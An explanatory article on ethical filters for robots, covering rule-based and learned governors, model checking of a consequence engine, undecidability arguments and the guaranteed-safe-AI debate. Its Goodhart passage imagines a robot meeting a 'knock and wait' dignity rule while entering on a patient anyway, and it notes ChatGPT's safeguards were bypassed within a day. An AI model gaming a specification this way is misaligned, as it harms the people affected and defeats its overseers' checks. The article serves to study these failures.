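# Why Learned Ethical Filters for Robots Lack Formal Guarantees and Readable Reasoning

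## What is an ethical filter on a robot?

An ethical filter, sometimes called an ethical governor, is a component that checks a robot's intended action against ethical norms and permits, changes or blocks it. Programmers wrote the norms for the first filters as rules. Newer ones, called learned filters, use a model that has learned from labelled examples which actions people accept. Researchers have proposed ethical filters for military drones, care robots and robot arms that work near people.

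An ethical filter checks what a robot plans to do before the motors receive their command. Suppose a nurse on a children's ward tells a care robot, "Give Mia her cocoa." Mia is three years old and the cocoa is close to boiling. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a standard arrangement of robot control in three layers, which turn goals into tasks and tasks into movements. Here the goal is to give Mia her cocoa. The tasks are to find the cup, grip it, drive to the bed and hold it out. The movements are a stream of numbers for the wheels, arm joints and gripper. The filter sits somewhere along this path. At the task level, for example, it receives the plan along with camera images that show a steaming cup, a small child and no adult beside the bed. It can let the plan through, change it so that the robot leaves the cup on a counter to cool and tells the nurse,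 or block it so that the arm returns to its resting position.

Such a filter can make two kinds of error. If it allows the plan, the cocoa may scald Mia. If it blocks cold drinks as well as hot ones, she goes thirsty, and the ward staff will probably soon switch the filter off. The *miss rate* is the share of truly unacceptable actions that a filter allows, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of truly acceptable actions that it blocks. A filter that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other.

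### From written rules to trained models

The idea comes from military robotics. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) designed a component that sits between a robot's controller and its weapons, named after the governor that keeps a steam engine within set bounds. It held a list of prohibitions and obligations from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, written in a logical form that a program could evaluate. The governor allowed a shot only if no prohibition applied and an obligation to fire did. In one simulated mission, a drone came upon enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside the zone where it had authority to fire, and its controller ordered an attack. The governor's memory recorded that the drone had identified the target and that the target was close to a cultural landmark. Together these facts matched a prohibition,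 so the governor blocked the attack and the system reported which constraint had applied.

Arkin deliberately left learning out of this design. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that his group feared a robot that could learn would start to generalise its targets in the field. He called deontic logic, a logic of prohibitions, permissions and obligations, just one approach to the problem. But he said it was more transparent than neural networks, which may give good results without providing an explanation afterwards.

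Later filters added prediction. The filter in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) ran on a small humanoid robot. About once a second, it generated a handful of possible actions, simulated the outcome of each for the robot and for the person beside it, and scored those outcomes against rules that were still written by a programmer.

In *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026) used a trained model to make the ethical judgement. They further trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on ETHICS, a collection of short descriptions of actions labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The model reads the description of a task, and the program turns its output into a risk score. If the score is below a threshold, the robot arm carries on; otherwise, it moves to a safe pose. In their evaluation,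 the model passed 419 of 1,285 unacceptable descriptions (a miss rate of about 33%) and flagged 324 of 1,497 acceptable ones (a false alarm rate of about 22%). These rates are for the language model alone, and adjusting the threshold on the risk score can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

### Where a learned filter can sit

A designer can have a learned filter check the robot's instructions, its plan together with the scene, or its movements, and this choice determines which wrongs the filter could catch.

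Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut apply their filter to the instruction, which takes little compute and happens before the robot moves. A request to hurt somebody is often clear from the words alone. But "Give Mia her cocoa" sounds harmless and doesn't mention Mia's age or the temperature of the cup, so a filter that reads only the sentence must give the same answer whether the drink is scalding or cold.

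A filter for the plan and the scene also needs images, and it often works alongside a *vision-language-action (VLA) model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. According to the model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), that network takes in text, images and the robot's readings of its own body, and outputs numbers that drive the robot. The card recommends that developers connect the VLA model to a separate reasoning model, which handles safety questions that depend on meaning. A benchmark that the company released in July 2026 tests whether the reasoning model will refuse an unsafe command from the action model, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. Some designs also give the reasoning model a robot constitution, a list of behavioural rules in ordinary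 language, as *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) proposes. A filter at this stage could catch the problem with the cocoa if the cameras pick up the relevant details, but a lid on the cup would hide the steam.

At the level of movement, the filter works with numerical quantities. *LEASH* (2026) lists force, power, speed and separation distance as the usual ones in work on robots near people. A component often called a safety layer changes commands as little as possible to keep the robot within a defined safe set. A trained model can supply part of this layer, such as a prediction of where a person will step next. The layer would slow the arm near Mia's face and hold the cup level, but it would still let the robot deliver near-boiling cocoa. *LEASH* describes a similar case, in which a robot follows a collision-free path and puts an electronic device in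 water.

Working systems tend to use several of these checks in layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier Google model, describes layers that run from reasoning about what a situation means, through respectful dialogue, down to collision avoidance.

### Physical safety and ethical compliance

Roboticists have traditionally used "safety" to mean physical safety, which *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines as keeping the robot and its environment out of a set of unsafe physical states. These include collisions, falls and too much force on a human partner. Because engineers can describe these states in terms of positions, speeds and forces, they have decades of mathematics for avoiding them.

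Sinha and colleagues add to this what they call semantic safety, meaning common-sense constraints that depend on what things are and who is there. Their examples of violations include serving peanuts to a person with an allergy, leaving a blanket on a space heater, and giving a whole blueberry to a one-year-old. The shape and position of a blueberry don't show that it is a snack for one person and a choking hazard for another. The cocoa is another example of semantic safety. The harm in these cases is still bodily, however, and Sinha and colleagues accept that there is no clear border between the two kinds of safety. They treat them as ends of a spectrum, along which judgements depend more and more on context and the harm takes longer to appear.

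Ethical compliance goes further, since it covers wrongs that leave no injury. A robot can humiliate a patient by rolling its eyes or making a rude comment. If it sweeps the rubbish under the rug, it deceives the person who asked for a clean floor. A flat rule against deceiving people would not work, however, because some deception is benign, and Sinha and colleagues give the example of hiding a phone from a toddler. Neglect is harder to pin down. Leaving Mia without a drink all afternoon would not show up in a robot's collision record. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes filters that use simulation to detect some harms of omission, such as failing to intercept a person who is heading into danger. But neglect usually builds up over hours, and withholding one drink may be reasonable when withholding the tenth is not. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) points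 out that ethical governors and the simulation-based filters that followed them evaluate single actions or short plans.

The two sets of norms overlap when a bodily injury is also a wrong, as it usually is. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin adapted the military governor for therapy sessions with people who have Parkinson's disease. The disease can freeze a patient's face, and the relationship suffers when caregivers misread the blank expression. The robot watches the session and steps in when somebody's dignity is at risk. Five of its six hand-written rules cover the patient's behaviour: yelling, using foul language, interrupting, falling silent and leaving the seat early. The sixth is an ordinary safety rule that applies when the patient or the caregiver is in danger.

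Sometimes the norms conflict. In an example from *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), a robot normally avoids bumping into a person but may choose to collide with her if she is about to fall into a hole. A filter that contained only the rule against collisions would let her fall. Even good evidence of physical safety therefore cannot replace evidence of ethical compliance. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) makes a related criticism, that current standards focus too much on hardware and too little on psychological and social harm.

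### Why designers turned to learning

Shim and Arkin's rules are easy to read, but a short list like theirs can cover only a little. The robot detects yelling by measuring the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes, then checking whether the voice stays above that level by a set margin for a set time. Quiet contempt from a caregiver triggers none of the rules. Shim and Arkin conceded that machines had difficulty detecting a slight change in the nuance of a sentence, and they hoped to add such signals later.

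Nallur notes that the designer of a rule-based filter must choose its rules in advance, so the filter works only in situations the designer foresaw. Even simple contradictions between rules and situations make it hard to guarantee behaviour. Arkin's answer was to limit the robot to narrow jobs. He told Weng that it is impossible to capture all human morality, or even all the laws of war, and that one should write down only what is relevant to a particular operation, such as clearing a building.

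A ward or a home cannot be narrowed in that way. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI for robotics?*, observe that control methods from structured industrial sites struggle even with the diversity of objects in a typical home. Ethical questions add to that difficulty. Two hundred objects, twenty kinds of people and ten rooms make 40,000 combinations, before counting the time of day, the person's health or what happened an hour ago. Sinha and colleagues conclude that nobody can list all the semantic constraints, and call for methods that learn them from data. A model that has seen many examples of hot, sharp and poisonous things near children may well respond correctly to a soup bowl that no programmer thought of.

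This is a good argument for learning, but learning does not solve the coverage problem. The training examples are also finite, and there is no longer a list to check for missing entries. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations on which developers trained or tested a model and those it meets in use. Google DeepMind states that its On-Device 2 model has a limited ability to generalise to tasks outside its training distribution. On one type of robot that the developers introduced only late in training, its success rate was 6.7% with little practice per task and 53.3% with the most. Those figures measure manual skill, but distribution shift probably affects ethical judgement too.

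The argument also does not apply equally to every norm. A hospital can write "no drink above 50 °C for a child under five" in one line, and a designer can keep that rule outside the trained model. The case for learning is strongest for the parts that are hard to write down, such as recognising that the thing in the gripper is a drink, that it is hot, and that Mia is about to take it.

### Proof and readable reasons

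Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut write that data-driven approaches "often lack formal guarantees of ethical compliance and interpretability". These are separate complaints.

A *formal guarantee* is a proof that a specification holds in every case that a stated model of the system and its surroundings allows. A *specification* states what the system must always or never do, precisely enough to check mathematically. The rule about drinks above 50 °C is close to a specification once somebody has defined what counts as handing over a drink and where the thermometer sits, but "Treat Mia with respect" is far too imprecise. Where no proof is available, testing may still give a *statistical guarantee*, which is a bound on how often a failure occurs, such as at most once in a thousand handovers. The bound holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, so a bound from tests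 on an adult ward does not carry over to Mia's ward.

*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can follow how a model actually reaches its output. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a decision that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. Suppose the robot stops and prints "The cup is too hot." Even if the cup is too hot, the message may misdescribe the computation. The model may have responded to the mug's red colour because most of the hot drinks in its training images came in red mugs.

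Engineers can prove how a network behaves without being able to read its reasoning. For example, a small neural network could take the temperature of a drink, in whole degrees from 0 to 100 °C, and the age of a child, in whole years from 0 to 17, and output "permit" or "block". An engineer can test all 1,818 possible inputs and prove, within this model, that the network never permits a drink above 50 °C for a child under five. The tests would not explain why the network blocks a lukewarm drink for a nine-year-old.

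A robot's reasons can also be readable without a proof that its behavior is ethical. Anyone can follow Shim and Arkin's rule about leaving the seat, which has the robot intervene if the pressure sensor detects nobody for longer than a set time. The rule includes this waiting time because, as Shim and Arkin warn, the sensor may report an empty seat when the patient has only shifted position. Their rule about yelling has similar limits, which they left to be set through experiments. Being able to read the seat rule does not prove that following it will preserve the patient's dignity.

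Good behaviour does not reveal a filter's reasoning either. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot may execute the correct behaviour for the wrong internal reasons, which makes later failures hard to anticipate. A filter that relied on the mug being red would pass every test on a ward that owned only red mugs. A hospital deciding whether to let the robot near Mia would want the proof, or at least the statistical bound. After a scald, an investigator would need to know what the filter responded to that day, which a proof about its outputs would not contain. Billard and colleagues call explainability essential for attributing responsibility in such accidents.

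## What would a proof of ethical compliance have to show?

A formal guarantee that a robot complies with a norm requires a specification, a model of the robot and its surroundings, and an argument that covers every case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls these the safety specification, the world model and the verifier. The paper points out that without a world model, an engineer can verify only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not how those outputs affect anyone.

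For the rule about hot drinks on Mia's ward, the specification could be that whenever the gripper lets go of a cup within reach of a child under five, the liquid in it is at 50 °C or below. The model must then include, among other things, a limit on the thermometer's error. If the thermometer can read up to 2 °C too low, a filter that permits readings up to 50 °C fails, because the drink might be at 52 °C, but a filter that permits readings only up to 48 °C passes. If the real thermometer later drifts until it reads 5 °C too low, the robot may hand over a drink at 53 °C even with the second filter. The proof will still be valid, because it covers only errors of up to 2 °C.

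Engineers can often prove ethical compliance for a hand-written filter by *model checking*, in which a program checks every possible execution of a system against a logical property.

### A robot, two people and a hole

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to a filter that Winfield, Blum and Liu had built in 2014. The filter ran on a small, simple robot called an e-puck, which had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other e-pucks stood in for humans walking towards the hole.

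Like Vanderelst and Winfield's later filter, this one was a *consequence engine*, which simulates the robot's actions in advance. In its abstract form, it scores the predicted outcome for each actor: 0 if the actor is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine passes on the robot's ordinary safe actions. Otherwise it passes on only the actions with the least unsafe outcome for the human, so the robot may bump into a person to keep her out of the hole.

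With one "human" in the arena, the robot diverted it every time. With two, it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The results depended on noise, on which "human" moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both. The trials tested the engine, the motors and the arena together, so a failed rescue doesn't show whether the engine broke its own rule or had no good option.

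The program on the physical robot was also more complicated than the rule. It scored each action by a weighted sum of several measures, such as distance to the target and danger to each actor, and took the action with the highest score. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* explains that verification required converting this scoring into logical reasoning about how severe an outcome was and who suffered it.

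The converted engine considers actors in order of priority, with humans above robots. Suppose the robot has three moves, each scored by the harm to each actor. If it carries on to its target, a woman falls into the hole (10) and the robot is safe (0). If it steps in front of her, they collide (4 each). If it cuts across the hole to reach her, they collide and the robot also falls in (4 for her, 14 for the robot). The engine first compares the woman's scores and rules out carrying on. It then compares the robot's scores for the two remaining moves and chooses to step in front of her.

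### What the model checker proved

The model checker needed a finite number of situations, but a physical arena has potentially infinitely many. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield therefore rebuilt the scenario as a 5 by 5 grid with the hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square in a straight line, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

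The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its target. It could not confirm that no human ever fell into the hole, because in this model humans do fall. In several positions the hole lies between the robot and a human who is about to step into it. A better ethical rule could not have prevented these falls, because the robot would fall in before it reached the human.

The researchers then tried a weaker property, which they wrote for the first human as:

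□(B(r, danger(h1)) ∧ B(r, path_to(h1))) → □¬B(r, h1(hole))

Here □ means "always", and B(r, p) means that the robot r believes p, that is, its program has stored p as a fact. As long as the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never believes that she has fallen. The checker proved this property and the same one for human 2.

The second proof should arouse some suspicion, because if both humans step towards the hole at once, the robot can help only one of them, and the property ought to fail for the other. It held because the robot's first move always took it to the same far corner. Whenever both humans were in danger, the hole lay between the robot and human 2, so the robot had no safe path to her and the property did not cover her fall. The authors call this an artefact, and note that a robot that chose at random between equally good squares would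 have produced a different result.

They also exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never fell, and human 2 fell with a probability of 0.71875. At least one human was therefore safe in every run on the grid, compared with 58% of the physical trials, and both were safe in about 28% of runs, compared with 9%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the crude grid, where the robot could cross the whole arena in one step, and to differences in how the humans moved. The calculation was sound, but its results would have been a badly misleading forecast for the real robots.

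The most general result came from checking the engine without an arena. The researchers gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. The checker explored all 65,536 possibilities (16 combinations for each of the four actions) and proved two properties. The engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do the same. It selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative is predicted to put the robot or the human in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

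These theorems hold for any arena, so they are more robust than anything proved on the grid, but they cover less. They take the predicted outcomes as given, so they are true but useless when the simulator fails to predict a fall. The engine evaluates only one action ahead, so it may choose an action that leads to a situation where every remaining option is bad. Its priorities are also set from outside, and it has no way to check whether they are right.

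### Later proofs about ethical governors

Dennis and Fisher continued this work with Bremner and Winfield in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer that simulates actions and logs each step. The paper describes the system as the first robot controller of its kind with formally verified ethical reasoning.

The supplementary proofs by Bremner and colleagues rely on an assumption about the world. The layer ranks actions by measures such as a person's distance from danger, and a ranking makes sense only if it has no cycles. They prove that theirs has none by assuming that real distances are transitive, meaning that if position x is closer to the danger than y, and y is closer than z, then x is closer than z. That assumption is uncontroversial for straight-line distance, but much less obvious for a ranking by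 "more humiliating than", which would also need it.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) revisit a related proof in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, about a robot that intercepts people on their way to danger. They used Asimov's three laws from science fiction as a test ethical code, though they acknowledge its obvious flaws. The laws require a robot to protect humans, to obey them unless that would cause harm, and to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two duties. The model checker covered every way two or three candidate tasks could compare under each law. It showed, for example, that if the governor chose a task that endangered the robot, every alternative broke one of the two higher laws. Dennis and Fisher note that the proof verified that the program followed the stated preferences, but did not validate those preferences against what the people concerned actually value.

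### Writing down harm and dignity

For "do not harm" to serve as a specification, someone must define both harm and what it means to cause it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for defining each but accept that neither is easy to formalise in general. Harm is also vague, in that people disagree about borderline cases. If the robot takes the cocoa away to cool and Mia cries for ten minutes, some parents would call that a small harm and others wouldn't call it harm at all.

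Engineers usually fall back on a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to correlate with what they care about. The 50 °C limit is one. Proxies are least reliable when a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a hospital translates "respect the patient's dignity" into "knock, then wait three seconds before entering". An engineer could prove that the robot always does this. But a robot that has learned to save time may knock, wait three seconds and enter while a patient is on the commode, which still meets the specification.

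A designer can choose a condition that is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary, such as "Never hand anything to a child". Compliance would be easy to prove, but the rule would cause an intolerable number of false alarms.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from Level 0, where there is none, to Level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. A robot constitution would be at Level 2, a specification in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets. Rules like the one about hot drinks belong at Level 3, which covers limited properties that people can write by hand in a formal language. Level 4 combines a logical formula with neural networks that decide when its terms apply. Such a formula might forbid the robot to hand over x if x is hot and the recipient is a small child, and rely on a network to recognise small children. A proof about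 the formula is only as reliable as the network, and networks are themselves hard to verify.

A designer can sometimes avoid the difficult term by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. Nobody can write down exactly what it means to classify every object correctly, but a safety requirement for the whole car is easier to state. On the ward, the requirement "no liquid above 50 °C touches the child" can be stated without defining what a cup looks like on camera. This approach doesn't help with dignity, because nobody can define the outcome for the whole system in that case.

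The paper's example of a household robot suggests how much remains to be done. The robot's specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans" but gives no formula for it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such worries that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. That is a fair reply to advocates of rival approaches, but someone still has to write the specification.

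### Disputed cases and conflicting norms

Dennis and Fisher write that, at the most abstract level, one wants to prove that a system always does the right thing. But many dilemmas have no agreed right answer. They mention the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. People judge the case very differently when small details of the story change. If nobody can state the correct output for a given input, it's hard to see what general property a proof should establish.

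One option is to rely on an expert's judgment. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes the "ethical Turing test" of Anderson and colleagues, which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The test provides verdicts only on the dilemmas posed, with no rule for others, and a different ethicist might give different verdicts. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set its risk criteria through collective deliberation. That is more legitimate, but the criteria may still not determine what a robot should do about a crying three-year-old.

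Another way is to write out the values and priorities and ask the people affected to approve them. Dennis and Fisher argue that this is not enough, citing a mistake they made while developing a smart home that could switch on the lights and try to evacuate people in a fire. The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology. One of its conditions is that a bad effect must never be the means to a good one. Dennis and Fisher gave "lights on" a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10.

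At night the house would not evacuate people. They needed the lights on to see their way out, so the model treated the small cost of electricity as a means to saving their lives. The principle forbids such a means even when the total is positive, as it was here at +9. Each line of the model looked like common sense, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people would have approved it. The original system's developers could not agree on a repair, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on.

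Checking specific scenarios exposes this kind of mistake. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, day or night, whatever else is true. People can agree on that requirement even if they disagree about the theory behind it. A set of such requirements works as a partial specification, and a proof can fully cover each one, but not cases the set leaves out.

When norms conflict, the specification must also state which one takes priority. In work on uncrewed aircraft, Dennis and Fisher ranked ethical principles by seriousness, with ties allowed. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* summarises the same group's earlier proof that an agent carried out a plan it knew to be unethical only when it had no ethical one, and that it then chose the least unethical plan. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook" for self-driving cars that can leave some pairs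 of rules unranked. This is more accurate when people haven't agreed which rule matters more, but a proof then can't show that the car resolves a conflict between those two rules correctly.

A complete ranking can still give bad answers. Under the consequence engine's strict priority for humans, the robot must accept its own destruction rather than move slightly too close to a person, and Dennis, Fisher and Winfield concede that this may be wrong. Their engine is also meant to add up scores over several people to limit the number harmed. With the scores above, bumping into three people scores 12 and letting one fall into the hole scores 10, so the engine would let that person fall, and a model checker would confirm that it had followed its priorities.

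### Does undecidability rule out the proof?

Some writers argue that even a perfect specification would not help, because verification is mathematically impossible. They start from the *halting problem*, the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. No program can do this in all cases. Suppose a program H could, and somebody used it to write a program D. D takes the text of another program as input and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops if and only if it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

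Rice's theorem extends the result. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) states the theorem as the claim that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property of arbitrary programs, and concludes that the guarantees of program verification "can never be total". A semantic property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. "Never permits an unethical action" would be such a property once defined.

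Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, turn this into a moral dilemma. An engineer with a villainous past has written the software for a railway switch. A robot guard must decide whether to let her go and install it. Their argument has six premises:

1. There is one right choice. If her program would never send a trolley onto a track where people are working, the guard must release her, and if it ever would, the guard must detain her.
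2. The guard has all the relevant information, because she hands over the source code.
3. Chance plays no part, since everything runs deterministically.
4. The guard is a computer, so it can compute only what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute.
5. The guard must choose correctly whatever program she has written.
6. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether some input will make it execute a given instruction, such as the one that throws the switch.

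Any such guard will therefore sometimes choose wrongly or never reach a decision, and an innocent engineer may stay in custody forever.

Premise 6 holds even if the engineer promises that her program always finishes quickly. Given any program B and input y, we can build a program A that, on an input of length n, runs B on y for n steps and throws the switch only if B has stopped by then. With an efficient simulation, A always finishes in time proportional to n. Some input makes A throw the switch if and only if B eventually stops on y, so a guard that could always judge programs like A could solve the halting problem.

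The mathematics is correct, and the argument depends mainly on premise 5. The theorems rule out a single checker that gives the right answer for all programs, but they still allow a proof about a particular program, especially one that its designers kept simple for that purpose. The checks on the consequence engine and the exhaustive test of the imaginary drinks filter are examples. Englert and colleagues note that it is easy to show that some programs stop, such as those without loops or jumps, and they accept that the hard cases might be rare and artificial.

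Premise 1 forbids the guard both to release a guilty engineer and to detain an innocent one. A guard that was allowed to detain some innocent engineers could refuse any program that arrives without a proof of safety. Checking a proof is a mechanical task that always ends, so this cautious guard would never let sabotage through, but it would turn away some harmless software whose developers couldn't find a proof. In the terms used for ethical filters, a checker for arbitrary programs can have a miss rate of zero or a false alarm rate of zero, but not both. Englert and colleagues recommend an approach much like the cautious guard's, in which regulators would require producers of intelligent machines to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check.

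*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) presents a broader version of the argument, treating the halting problem as a basic limitation of all artificial agents because a machine can't determine in advance whether it will find a solution or search for ever. The designer of a hospital ward robot can handle this with a simple time limit. If the filter hasn't reached a decision within a fifth of a second, the arm returns to its resting position.

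### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want quantitative guarantees for AI systems far more capable than a consequence engine. A guarantee might be a proof that the system never violates its specification, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does. They argue that testing alone can't provide this, because testers may miss failures that users soon find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

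Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal doesn't require an exact model of the world. For people, they suggest a model that lists a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them, and a verifier that checks the specification against all of them. The robot with the cocoa can assume that Mia's hand may go anywhere within arm's length at up to a certain speed. If the cup is safe for every such movement, the robot doesn't need to predict which one she will make.

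They also show how uncertainty about the model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps guarantees that the specification holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a step every second, the guaranteed probability falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, or about 17 minutes. With ε at one in a million, it is still 99.9% after the same number of steps. The guarantee therefore depends on how well someone can justify the value of ε, and the proof itself does not help with that justification.

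Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, and that no engineered system in the world today comes with a proof about its physical behaviour. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail. The verification did not cover the parachute, the terrain or a faulty transistor. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, programming and software failures account for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

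Dickson thinks the threats people worry about most are even harder to model, because they involve human bodies and minds. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell. He thinks a proof that a new virus is harmless would need years of simulated time for an entire human body. He also raises a practical objection that applies well to robots, which is that even with a flawless proof, a buyer can't easily tell whether the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, down to its wiring.

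Supporters answer that Dickson uses the wrong standard. Martinez Suñe points out that the specification may itself contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 can be accurate without giving the temperature, and a safety proof often needs nothing more than such a bound. For viruses, the paper proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and refusing to make the virus if one could. It accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds considers the biology in proposals of this kind hopelessly beyond the state of the art and speaks of "a thousand years of progress".

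The reply also relies on monitors that compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a more cautious controller when the two diverge. It suggests that cryptographic methods could tie a proof to a specified machine. These precautions are sensible, but a cryptographic signature would not reveal a worn joint in the robot's arm.

The two sides are closer on robots than their titles suggest. Dickson expects verification to make cars and drones safer by checking their approximate models at runtime. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for well-understood domains, such as electrical grids, but concedes that it doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do, which include most of ethical compliance on a ward. A commenter on that paper asks how anybody would build a cautious but sound model of human psychology. A model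 of Mia's arm can use a maximum reach and speed, but nobody has proposed a comparable limit for her feelings or those of the patient in the next bed. Almost any remark could humiliate somebody on a bad day, so a filter that had to be safe against every possible reaction would never let the robot speak.

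## How does a learned ethical filter work, and how often is it wrong?

A learned filter's model learns from examples that people have judged, so no one has to define harm or dignity. In a March 2026 preprint, Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe a governor for robot arms that is easy to examine because its whole decision procedure is twelve lines long. They tested it on simulated task descriptions, not on a robot working near people.

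### From an instruction to a safe pose

The governor receives text, such as "Give Mia her cocoa." A tokenizer splits the text into words and parts of words and replaces each with a number. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, turns these numbers into two scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, scores of 1.1 for "unsafe" and −1.1 for "safe" give a probability of about 0.9 for "unsafe".

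From this probability, p, the governor computes a risk score:

R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

The authors measure the model's uncertainty with U, which is 1 minus the larger of the two probabilities. V, which they call dispersion, is the variance of the two probabilities. They set the three weights empirically. The governor sends the arm to its safe pose if R reaches a threshold τ, whose value the authors don't give.

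### What the risk score adds to the probability

With only two classes, the formula contains just one piece of information, although it appears to combine three. This follows from the formula in a few lines, though it isn't in the paper.

The probability of "safe" is 1 − p, so U is the smaller of p and 1 − p. The mean of the two probabilities is always 0.5, and each lies the same distance from it. The variance is therefore (p − 0.5)² if we divide by the number of values (population variance), or 2(p − 0.5)² if we divide by one less than that (sample variance). With sample variance, the risk score simplifies to:

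- R = 0.4p² + 0.4p + 0.1 when p is at most 0.5
- R = 0.4p² + 0.3 when p is at least 0.5

Both expressions increase with p and both give R = 0.4 at p = 0.5, so R strictly increases with p. The same is true with population variance.

| p | U | R with sample variance | R with population variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.624 | 0.592 |

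The paper doesn't state which variance it uses. It reports scores up to about 0.67, but R can't exceed 0.65 with population variance, so it probably uses sample variance.

U and V therefore never change which of two instructions counts as riskier, and any threshold on R is equivalent to a threshold on p. Setting τ to 0.4 blocks every instruction with p of 0.5 or more, and setting it to 0.5 blocks those with p above about 0.71. U and V also counteract each other, since U is largest when the model is undecided and V is largest when it is certain. Even when the model is certain that an instruction is harmless, the instruction scores 0.10, all from V.

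A different measure of uncertainty could have added information that a single value of p would not show. For example, a designer could train several models and raise the risk score when they disagree.

### Counting the errors

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut report how the language model classified 2,782 texts:

| | Model: acceptable | Model: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Label: acceptable | 1,173 | 324 |
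| Label: unacceptable | 419 | 866 |

The model classified 2,039 of them correctly, an accuracy of 73.3%. A program that labelled every text acceptable would have scored 53.8%. The miss rate is 32.6% and the false alarm rate is 21.6%. If the table counts a text as unacceptable when p is at least 0.5, as is usual, the whole governor has the same miss and false alarm rates when τ is 0.4.

Unacceptable texts make up 46% of this set, but they would probably be much rarer among the instructions on a hospital ward. Suppose a robot receives 10,000 instructions, 100 of them unacceptable, and the filter's error rates stay the same. The filter would stop about 67 of the unacceptable instructions and let about 33 through. It would also block about 2,140 acceptable ones. About 97% of its interventions would then be false alarms, so a nurse who saw the arm retreat would have good reason to assume that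 nothing was wrong.

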